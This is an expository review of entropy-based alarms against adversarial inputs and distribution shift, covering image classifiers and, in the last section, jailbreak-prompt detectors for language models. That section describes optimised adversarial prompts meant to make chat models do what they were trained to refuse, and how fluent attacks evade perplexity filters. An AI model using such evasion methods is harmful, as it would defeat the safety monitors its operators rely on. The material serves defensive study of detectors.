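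An attacker who knows that an alarm uses entropy can cause false alarms by raising the entropy of harmless inputs, without having to change any predicted labels. Suppose a system receives 100,000 clean inputs a day and its alarm has a false positive rate of 1%, which gives 1,000 false alarms. If the attacker raises the entropy of 5,000 of those inputs above the threshold, the total rises to about 5,950, since about 50 of them would have triggered the alarm anyway. If the operators respond by raising the threshold, an attack that does change a label is more likely to go undetected.

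Arce and colleagues found it easier to raise entropy than to lower it, so an attacker may find it easier to flood an entropy alarm with false alerts than to keep an uncertain prediction from triggering it. However, PGD often produces low-entropy predictions even when low entropy isn't part of its objective, so an attacker who wants a wrong label may not have to do anything extra to hide it.

### Do robust classifiers have more trustworthy entropy?

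Ledda and colleagues argue that uncertainty doesn't need a special defence, because adversarial training already makes it harder to manipulate. They measure this with the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can give an image within the limit ε.

Their theory covers two classes and unlimited training data. Suppose an ambiguous image belongs to class A with true probability z. Ordinary training then leads the network to predict exactly z. In adversarial training, the attacker can lower the probability of whichever label is correct by some amount β. If the network gives class A a probability of α before the attack, its average loss is

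−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best prediction:

α = z − β(2z − 1)

The network therefore moves its prediction towards 0.5. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, it predicts 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy on the clean image rises from 0.33 to 0.57.

Ledda and colleagues use this result to argue that the range of entropy an attacker can reach narrows at both ends. If adversarial training leaves fewer images that an attacker can push to the decision boundary, fewer images can reach maximum entropy. A robust network also starts with higher entropy, so an attacker has to lower it further to reach any given low value.

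The argument about the lower end is weaker. A clean image with a margin of 5 has an entropy of 0.04, so an attacker can't lower it by more than that. At a margin of 1.5 the entropy is 0.48, so an attacker could lower it by much more. By the theorem, clean entropy is higher after adversarial training, but whether the span is narrower also depends on how far an attacker can move the margin.

They then measured the span in 23 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers. They used PGD with 150 steps on 8,000 images from each dataset, with a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Robust accuracy in this selection is the accuracy under attack that RobustBench lists:

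| Network | Images | Robust accuracy | Mean span (nats) | Maximum possible entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addepalli 2022, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 52% | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| Peng 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 71% | 0.37 | 2.30 |
| Engstrom 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 49% | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| Xu 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 64% | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| Liu 2023, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58% | 1.35 | 6.91 |
| Engstrom 2019 | ImageNet | 29% | 2.27 | 6.91 |

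One CIFAR-10 network had an even smaller span of 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues marked that result as unreliable because the network's design tends to give attackers misleading gradients.

Robust accuracy only roughly predicted the span. The CIFAR-10 network with the widest span had a robust accuracy of 64%, and the one with the narrowest reliable span had 52%. Images also differed in ways the averages don't show. When the attacker raised entropy in four of the CIFAR-10 networks, some images stayed near 0.1 nats while others rose to about 1.6.

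All 23 classifiers were robust, so these figures don't show how much adversarial training helped. The only comparison with an undefended network was on the task of labelling every pixel in photographs with one of 21 classes. The mean span was 0.25 nats for the robust network and 2.64 for the undefended one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks also had different designs, so adversarial training may not account for all of the difference.

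Ledda and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could disguise unfamiliar images as familiar ones. They used entropy to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images in ten classes that the networks had never seen, then lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images with perturbations of at most 8/255. The AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 in five of six robust networks, and from 0.84 to 0.35 in the sixth, which had the widest span. They describe the damage as less severe than the complete failure of undefended networks. That is fair for the first five, but an AUROC of 0.65 is still too low for a useful alarm.

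### A less favourable result for adversarial training

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, found that an adversarially trained network did worse than an undefended one under an attack that raised entropy. They trained Bayesian networks on handwritten digits and allowed a Euclidean change of up to 2. Besides standard adversarial training, they tested versions that represent uncertainty about the attacker by adding randomness to the training attacks:

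| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, entropy attack | Average loss, clean | Average loss, entropy attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| One-step attacks with random noise | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Random mixture of attacks | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

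The loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y. All three defended networks were trained on both clean and attacked images or on various attacks.

Most of the gap between 0.89 and 0.79 existed before the attack. The entropy attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by 8. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that this adversarial training failed to help than that it made the network much easier to manipulate.

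The two papers also measured different things. Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker could move entropy, while Arce and colleagues measured accuracy and loss after an attack that tried to raise entropy. Ledda and colleagues chose their networks from a leaderboard of robust ones, whereas the adversarially trained digit network used by Arce and colleagues was hardly robust and classified only 14% of PGD images correctly.

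The losses suggest that the digit network never reached the equilibrium that Ledda and colleagues assume. Giving all ten digits equal probability would produce a loss of 2.30, but the network's loss on clean images was 2.82, even though it labelled 87% of them correctly. It must have given the correct class almost no probability in many of its mistakes, whereas the theory predicts cautious outputs.

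The last two rows of the table fit Ledda and colleagues' view better. The two networks that did become robust to PGD lost only 3 points under the entropy attack. Standard adversarial training also helped on regression data. It reduced the typical error in predicted wine quality under the entropy attack from 15.63 for the undefended network to 6.70, though training on the random mixture reduced it to 1.12. The results favour the claim that entropy is harder to manipulate in robust classifiers, but a defender can't assume that adversarial training has made a classifier robust.

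### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust up to ε/2. A detector therefore gains less than it might seem from being able to reject a suspicious image without working out what it shows.

The detector here includes a classifier and either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Rejecting the clean image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

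The new classifier receives an image x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label for x̂. Otherwise, it searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that range, so the new classifier's label is also correct.

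Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust up to ε/2, a defender can build a detector for distance ε by rejecting any image that has a neighbour within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. The detector's clean accuracy is only guaranteed to match the classifier's accuracy under attack, because it may also reject clean images.

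The theorem defines the robust classifier and proves that it exists, but neither construction is practical for an ordinary deep network, because nobody has an efficient way to search every image within a given distance. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no extra training data and current evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does.

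This gives a way to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. For example, the claim that a detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly against any attack within 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best result at the time, without extra data, was about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

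The theorem assumes that the detector handles every possible change within ε, including changes that no known attack would find. An entropy alarm that catches 60% of ordinary PGD images doesn't meet that condition, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But the theorem does make it very unlikely that an entropy threshold could make a fragile classifier secure, since that would amount to solving robust classification without new training data.

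## Entropy as an alarm for failing models and attacked streams

An entropy threshold that is nearly useless for judging a single input can still show that a long stream of inputs has changed, because averaging mostly cancels random differences between inputs but preserves a shift that many of them share. The operator can't tell from the average which inputs caused the alarm.

### How many inputs a weak signal needs

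Suppose an attack raises entropy by d on average, measured in standard deviations of the clean entropies. If attackers have altered a share f of n inputs, the mean of the batch rises by f·d. With independent inputs, the clean mean varies from batch to batch with a standard error of 1/√n, so the rise in standard errors is

f · d · √n

A d of 1.19 gives an AUROC of 0.80 if the scores are normally distributed with equal variance. With this d and an alarm set three standard errors above the clean mean, the expected rise reaches the threshold at about 640 inputs if 10% of them are adversarial. If 1% are adversarial, it takes about 64,000, because dividing the share by ten multiplies the number needed by a hundred.

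Only 0.13% of clean batches would set off this alarm, but at these sizes it would also miss about half of the attacked batches. To catch 90% of them, the batches must be roughly twice as large, with 1,300 and 130,000 inputs.

Bigger batches make a short burst of attacks harder to detect. If attackers send k inputs and then stop, the mean rises by k·d/√n standard errors, which shrinks as the batch size n grows. A burst of 64 attacks raises the mean of 640 inputs by three standard errors, but the mean of 6,400 inputs by less than one.

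The formula also assumes that the operator knows the clean mean exactly and that this mean never changes. With 1% of inputs attacked, the mean rises by only 0.012 standard deviations, and a slightly darker evening or a new group of users could easily raise it as much. Collecting more data reduces the random error but makes the alarm more sensitive to harmless drift. Correlated inputs, such as successive video frames, also carry less information than the formula assumes.

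### When the mean does not move

Attacks can raise entropy on some inputs and lower it on others, as FGSM and PGD did in the experiments by Schweighofer and colleagues. If entropy rises by d on half the attacked inputs and falls by d on the other half, the mean stays the same no matter how many inputs the operator collects.

The spread still changes. If entropies follow a bell curve, the variance of the batch rises from 1 to 1 + f·d², and the standard error of a variance estimated from n inputs is about √(2/n). With d = 1.19 and 10% of inputs attacked, the rise equals three standard errors at about 900 inputs. That is not many more inputs than detecting a shift in the mean would require if every attack moved entropy in the same direction.

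A test of the whole distribution covers both cases. For example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of clean and new inputs that fall below each entropy value and measures the largest difference. It can detect a surplus of inputs at both ends, or a cluster at an unusual value, without the operator choosing a direction in advance. It is usually somewhat less sensitive to a simple shift of the mean than a test of the mean itself.

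No test of entropy can detect an attack when clean and attacked inputs have the same distribution of entropies, as in the earlier example where the attack lowered every margin by 8. A batch test for that attack has to use something else, such as the inputs themselves or the features inside the network.

### Batch tests for attacks

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested the inputs themselves. They compared a set of attacked inputs with a set of clean ones using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a measure of similarity between two inputs, κ:

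MMD² = average κ within the first set + average κ within the second − 2 × average κ between the sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, two inputs from different sets are on average as similar as two from the same set, and the result is zero apart from chance. The researchers reshuffled the inputs between the sets 10,000 times to see how large the result gets when the grouping is random. They raised an alarm if the original result was in the top 5% of the reshuffled results. About 95% of clean samples passed.

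They counted an attack as confidently detected if all 200 repetitions of the test raised an alarm. These are the smallest samples that achieved this:

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Android malware | Medical data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a linear classifier | 10 | 10 | – |
| Attack on a decision tree | Missed even at 500 | 50 | 50 |

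The attack that escaped detection on digits changes one pixel on average, and the MMD of the altered digits was no larger than that of ordinary test images. Discarding some pixel values from clean digits, a harmless change, raised the MMD to 2.16, while the strongest FGSM attack raised it to 0.60. An operator using this test would need to rule out harmless changes before treating a high MMD as a sign of attack.

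The sample sizes also apply to the easiest case, where every input in the suspicious set is adversarial. Detecting a shift in a mean takes a number of inputs proportional to 1/f², where f is the fraction that are adversarial. If this test scales the same way, one that needs 50 inputs when all are adversarial would need about 5,000 when 10% are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack and found the test ineffective. They argued that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial inputs.

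Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, made two such changes. They compare features from the network's last hidden layer instead of pixels, and they measure how spread out the features are instead of where they are centred. The first of their two statistics, variance discrepancy, computes

V = average κ of each input with itself − average κ between different inputs

for the clean reference set and again for the new window of inputs, and squares the difference. A tightly clustered window gives a small V and a scattered one a large V. Squaring means that the defender doesn't have to guess which way attacks will move it.

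The second statistic adds random noise to each image 200 times, computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features, and uses MMD to compare the matrices from the new window with those from the reference set. The combined test, USAD, weights the two statistics by how they vary and overlap on clean data, and reshuffles inputs between the two sets to fix the false alarm rate at 5%.

The researchers describe both statistics as measures of uncertainty, but neither uses predictive entropy. They motivate the statistics by arguing that adversarial inputs often lie near decision boundaries, which is also the usual argument for entropy. The test doesn't depend on inputs lying near a boundary, since variance discrepancy responds to unusually concentrated features as well as scattered ones.

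On a CIFAR-10 network, USAD detected every window of 10 PGD images with perturbations limited to 4/255, while an earlier MMD test on the same kind of features detected 29%. When PGD was also set to minimise the test statistic, USAD still detected 82% of windows of 10 and nearly all windows of 20. It detected only 45% of windows of 50 adversarial images from a Carlini–Wagner attack designed to evade the test.

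Mixing in clean images weakened the signal much as the formula for the mean predicts. Zhou and colleagues calculate that halving the attacked share requires about four times as many samples. They tested this with PGD at a limit of 8/255 and a reference set of 100 clean images:

| Share attacked | Alarms, windows of 50 | Alarms, windows of 200 | Alarms, windows of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
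| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | – | 6% | 7% |

At 1%, the test's detection rate was barely higher than its false alarm rate. Larger windows would not have fixed this, because the reference set stayed at 100. The standard error of the difference between two means is √(1/n + 1/r), where n is the window size and r is the size of the reference set, so with r = 100 it never falls below 0.1. To detect rare attacks, an operator needs a large clean reference set as well as a large window.

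The combination was not always better. At a limit of 4/255, with 20% of a 50-image window attacked, variance discrepancy alone raised an alarm 78% of the time, while USAD did so 35% of the time. The second statistic had almost no power in that test and probably weakened the signal from the first.

Zhou and colleagues also ran each statistic on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes. Variance discrepancy flagged 9.8% of these harmless windows and the noise statistic flagged 7.8%, compared with the intended 5%. When the thresholds were raised so that only 1% of the harmless windows set off an alarm, more than 99% of fully attacked windows were still detected. This is a good result, but the shift is mild because CIFAR-10.1 closely resembles the original collection. A dirty lens or a new camera might change the features much more.

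### Estimating accuracy without labels

Averaging entropy over many inputs detects a failing model more easily than an attack. Fog or a worn sensor affects most inputs, so the affected fraction f is close to 1, and it usually makes a classifier less certain. The operator also wants to know whether a change has hurt accuracy, because a drop from 95% to 70% needs a response and a harmless shift doesn't.

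The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy is its average confidence, meaning the mean of the top probability it assigns to each input. The two are equal if the classifier is calibrated, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Most networks are overconfident, so the estimate is usually too high.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, correct for this by using only the change in confidence:

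estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

Suppose a classifier was 76% accurate on labelled test data with an average confidence of 80%, and its average confidence on new data is 65%. If we use average confidence as the estimate of accuracy, we get 65% for the new data. The "difference of confidences" method instead subtracts the 15-point drop in confidence from the test accuracy, which gives 61%. This second estimate is right if the classifier is as overconfident on the new data as it was on the test data.

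They tried the same idea with average entropy. A rise of 0.3 nats doesn't translate directly into percentage points of accuracy, so they fitted a line relating entropy changes to accuracy losses on artificially corrupted images. They then applied it to natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames. Entropy predicted accuracy less well than confidence did, but better than several measures of distance between the two datasets' features. Those distances worked on unseen kinds of artificial corruption but did worse on natural shifts than plain average confidence.

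Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a count of inputs beyond a threshold. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), can use entropy as its score. If the classifier is wrong on 8% of labelled inputs, the operator sets the threshold so that 8% of those inputs have higher entropy. If 20% of new inputs exceed the threshold, the estimated error rate is 20%. The estimate is accurate as long as the number of inputs above the threshold equals the number misclassified, even if they are not the same inputs.

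The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of several estimates of the error rate after temperature scaling on the original data. In the disagreement column, the estimate is the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks predict different labels. Living-17 is a set of animal photographs, and its last row shows results for breeds and species missing from the network's training data.

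| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC, top probability | ATC, entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, familiar animals | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, unfamiliar animals | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 | 11.4 |

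ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but neither entropy nor the top probability was consistently the better score for it. With two classes, the choice of score makes no difference.

If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, labeling 100 randomly chosen inputs by hand gives an estimate of that accuracy with a standard error of 3 points, whatever the shift. ATC's estimates are about that accurate on the easier shifts and much less accurate on unfamiliar animals. ATC is most useful where even 100 labels are expensive or slow to obtain.

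Garg and colleagues also proved that no method for estimating accuracy without labels works for every shift. Suppose a lender's applicants look the same as last year but more of them now default. The model produces the same probabilities as before, so any estimate based on its inputs and outputs stays the same while accuracy falls. Estimating accuracy therefore requires an assumption about how the new inputs relate to their labels, such as that identical inputs still have the same chance of each label.

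### Failures with low entropy

Entropy can also miss a failure when the inputs have changed. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers on 16 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean and slightly corrupted images, but its calibration error rose significantly at higher strengths. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

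Entropy can rise even when a classifier is poorly calibrated. A classifier whose accuracy drops by 40 points may lose only 20 points of confidence, which is enough to trigger an alarm, but an accuracy estimate based on that confidence would be far too high. The alarm fails completely only when entropy stays low. When Ovadia and colleagues gave digit classifiers images of letters, most of the methods they compared had very low entropy, although no answer could be right.

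*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes the same problem in radar detectors, which tend to become overconfident when the echoes they receive drift away from the training data. They may then give wrong classes a high probability, so average confidence underestimates the error rate. ATC can also be badly biased if the relationship between the score and the errors changes.

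Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, measured the errors of these estimates on 197 shifted datasets. The datasets were corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and skin-lesion photographs from seven other collections, and the networks had seen far more examples of some classes than of others. These are the mean errors in percentage points, with one correction for all classes and with a separate correction for each predicted class:

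| Method | One correction | Separate corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature-scaled confidence | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| ATC | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single correction can make these errors cancel out on the original data but fail when the class proportions change. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, the average error was 27 points, and separate corrections only reduced it to 22.

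Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend their method mainly for changes of scanner, hospital or imaging procedure, where the link between confidence and correctness largely holds. For more severe shifts, they advise checking a small labelled sample.

The predicted labels can sometimes reveal a failure that entropy misses. Suppose a ten-class network starts labelling every image "cat" with complete certainty. Its entropy is zero and its average confidence is 100%, but if only a tenth of the images are cats, 90% of its answers are wrong. One of the baseline estimators in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses this idea, measuring how far the mix of new predictions is from the mix of labels in the original data. This works only if the true mix has stayed about the same, and it would not detect a network that mistook equal numbers of cats for dogs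 and dogs for cats.

### Distance as the sign of shift

Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, use the Mahalanobis distance in feature space to decide how far to trust a prediction. Their method leaves the trained network alone and blends its prediction with a cautious fallback:

p(y|x) = T(x) · p_network(y|x) + (1 − T(x)) · p_fallback(y|x)

The weight T(x) decreases as inputs get farther from the training data, approaching zero at extreme distances. For classifiers, the method blends logits, and the default fallback is based on the network's average logits on its training data. Predictions far from the training data therefore become less confident, even if the network's original prediction was highly confident.

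TrustMix can learn from clean validation data alone how quickly to withdraw trust, because some clean inputs are already unusual. Removing the most distant validation inputs typically hurt performance on shifted data much more than removing the same number at random.

One baseline is a form of temperature scaling that uses the entropy of each prediction. The table compares the methods by calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on clean images and on images with the strongest corruptions. The network is a WideResNet for CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer for ImageNet.

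| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| Entropy-based temperature scaling | 0.039 | 0.269 | 0.040 | 0.119 |
| TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

TrustMix was better calibrated than the entropy-based method in all four columns. Its lead over ordinary temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was within the margin of error, since each figure averages only three runs. On ImageNet, the uncorrected network happened to be better calibrated on corrupted images than on clean ones, and both temperature methods removed this advantage by adjusting the network to clean data.

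Calibration is only part of prediction quality. TrustMix and the entropy-based method had about the same average cross-entropy loss on corrupted images from both collections.

The distance was a modest guide to failure. Its rank correlation with the network's loss on individual inputs was 0.32 to 0.40 for the three image classification tasks and only 0.08 for predicting the power output of a ship's engine. Ziomek and colleagues don't report this correlation for entropy, so we can't tell from their experiments which is the better warning sign. They also didn't test attacks or set an alarm threshold.

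These results are compatible with those of Guillory and colleagues, who tried and failed to estimate the loss of accuracy from a single feature distance between two whole datasets. TrustMix requires only that predictions tend to be worse for more distant inputs, and it learns the strength of that tendency for each network.

### How early is an early warning?

The natural measure of how early an alarm goes off is the detection delay, the number of inputs that arrive between the start of a change and the first alarm. A delay means little without a false alarm rate, because an alarm that goes off constantly has no delay. A fair comparison therefore sets every method to the same average number of clean inputs between false alarms, then measures each method's detection delay.

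The formula for the batch mean can be turned into a delay. Suppose 10% of inputs become adversarial at the start of a window, d is again 1.19, and the operator checks the mean once per window. Each threshold below allows one false alarm in about 474,000 clean inputs:

| Inputs per window | Chance of an alarm in each attacked window | Average delay in inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 | 3% | 5,500 |
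| 640 | 50% | 1,270 |
| 1,280 | 93% | 1,380 |
| 2,560 | More than 99.9% | 2,560 |

The window with the highest detection rate is slower than some others because the operator has to wait for it to fill. Even with the shortest delay in the table, about 127 adversarial inputs get through before the alarm. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but it may make the alarm useless for a system where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

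The studies of batch tests and accuracy estimates do not measure delay. Grosse and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues report how often a test detects a batch of a given size, and Garg and colleagues and Guillory and colleagues report errors on fixed datasets. Zhou and colleagues suggest running their test on a sliding window over incoming inputs, but they evaluate it on separate batches.

Their detection rates give a rough estimate of the average detection delay if successive windows are independent. With 10% of inputs attacked, USAD's 65% detection rate in windows of 50 means an average delay of about 77 inputs, and its 96% rate in windows of 1,000 means about 1,040. The short window detects attacks sooner but raises more false alarms. At a 5% false alarm rate per window, 100,000 clean inputs would produce about 100 false alarms with the short window and 5 with the long one.

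## Token entropy as a warning of adversarial prompts

A language model is also a classifier: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has 32,000 classes and a maximum entropy of 10.4 nats. The model makes a prediction at every position, so a 200-token prompt gives 200 entropies, which a detector can pool much as a stream monitor pools many inputs.

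An adversarial prompt is designed to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker doesn't have to stay within a small distance ε of a clean original, because usually nobody inspects the prompt before it reaches the model.

### Entropy, surprisal and perplexity

A detector can measure entropy while the model reads the prompt or while it writes the answer. It can also measure how improbable the prompt's actual tokens were. The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over T tokens:

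perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects on average, so the two can differ widely at a single position:

| Probabilities of four possible next tokens | Token that follows | Entropy (nats) | Surprisal (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | The most probable one | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | One of the others | 0.17 | 4.61 |
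| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Any of them | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A stray token in a predictable sentence raises perplexity at once. It raises entropy only at later positions, and only if it makes the model's predictions of the following text less certain.

### Gibberish and fluent attacks

In 2023, automated searches for adversarial prompts mostly produced gibberish, because they looked for any text that changed the model's behaviour and did not reward readable language. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored such prompts with GPT-2, an older language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, or an average surprisal of more than 6.9 nats per token.

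Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher still. They included short phrases, computer code, mathematics, misspelled English and text in other languages. Many of these prompts were very short, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-optimised adversarial prompts in the test set but none of the 23 written by people, which read like normal text.

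Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters on five chat models. One measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other checked for high perplexity in any stretch of ten tokens. Both stopped at least 99% of the machine-optimised prompts, but they also flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter that rejects flagged prompts outright.

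Later search methods also rewarded fluency, which weakens the signal. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a perplexity filter for emails that might contain hidden instructions. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. According to the report, code, web addresses and mathematics could also cause many false alarms.

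### A running sum of entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, looked for a sustained rise in entropy partway through a prompt. They studied attacks that add machine-optimised text to a harmful request. They reasoned that a fluent attack needs high-entropy positions, where many next tokens are plausible, because these give the optimiser more choices.

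The detector first needs to know what entropy is normal. Most chat systems put the same instructions, called the system prompt, before every user's message. The detector takes the median μ of the entropies at the system prompt's tokens, and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of those entropies from μ. A few unusual tokens hardly affect either value. It then standardises the entropy H_t at each token of the user's message:

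Z_t = (H_t − μ) / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the entropies follow a bell curve. Finally, the detector keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k)

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. This is CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a sequence. The main experiments set the allowance k to zero.

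Suppose the system prompt gives a median of 2.0 nats and a scale of 0.8, and the threshold is 6:

| Token | Entropy (nats) | Z | Running sum W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

No token has a Z above 2, but the sum reaches the threshold of 6 at the seventh token. The sum was last zero at token 3, so the detector estimates that the change began at token 4. A single spike of 5 among otherwise normal tokens would not have set off the alarm.

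Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the method on six open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they used 1,012 adversarial prompts from five families of attack and 1,012 harmless ones, half of them from a multilingual collection of questions. They chose harmless prompts with the same spread of perplexities as three of the more fluent attacks. This made whole-prompt perplexity useless by design, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.51. The fairer comparison is with perplexity in short windows, using the best window length for each model:

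| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Entropy sum, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Entropy sum, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67 here. The entropy sum scored clearly higher on the LLaMA models and Qwen2.5-14B, but the differences on the other three models were small compared with the variation between test splits.

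On LLaMA-2-7B, 80% of the prompts that the detector flagged were adversarial. Together with the F1 score, this implies that it caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 100 were adversarial, only about 4% of flagged prompts would be attacks. Whenever the detector caught an attack, it raised the alarm inside the added text rather than in the request before it. Windowed perplexity located attacks much less precisely.

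The running sum over many tokens contributed more to these results than entropy did. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced entropy with surprisal on LLaMA-2-7B, the F1 score rose from 0.82 to 0.87. Without a running sum, the best single token gave an F1 score of 0.70 for entropy and 0.73 for surprisal. They kept entropy because it fits their system-prompt baseline.

The entropy sum also lost its lead over windowed perplexity when they set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family. Depending on how many families they included, the average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49 for the entropy sum and 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. These scores are lower partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts, but that imbalance was the same for both methods.

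A detector with this many false alarms may still be useful for choosing which prompts to check further. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran it before LLaMA Guard, a separate language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were adversarial, the entropy sum let 42% of prompts skip the first version of LLaMA Guard. The share of attacks caught fell only from 85% to 82%. They chose the threshold using results from the same stream, so the saving would probably be smaller in practice.

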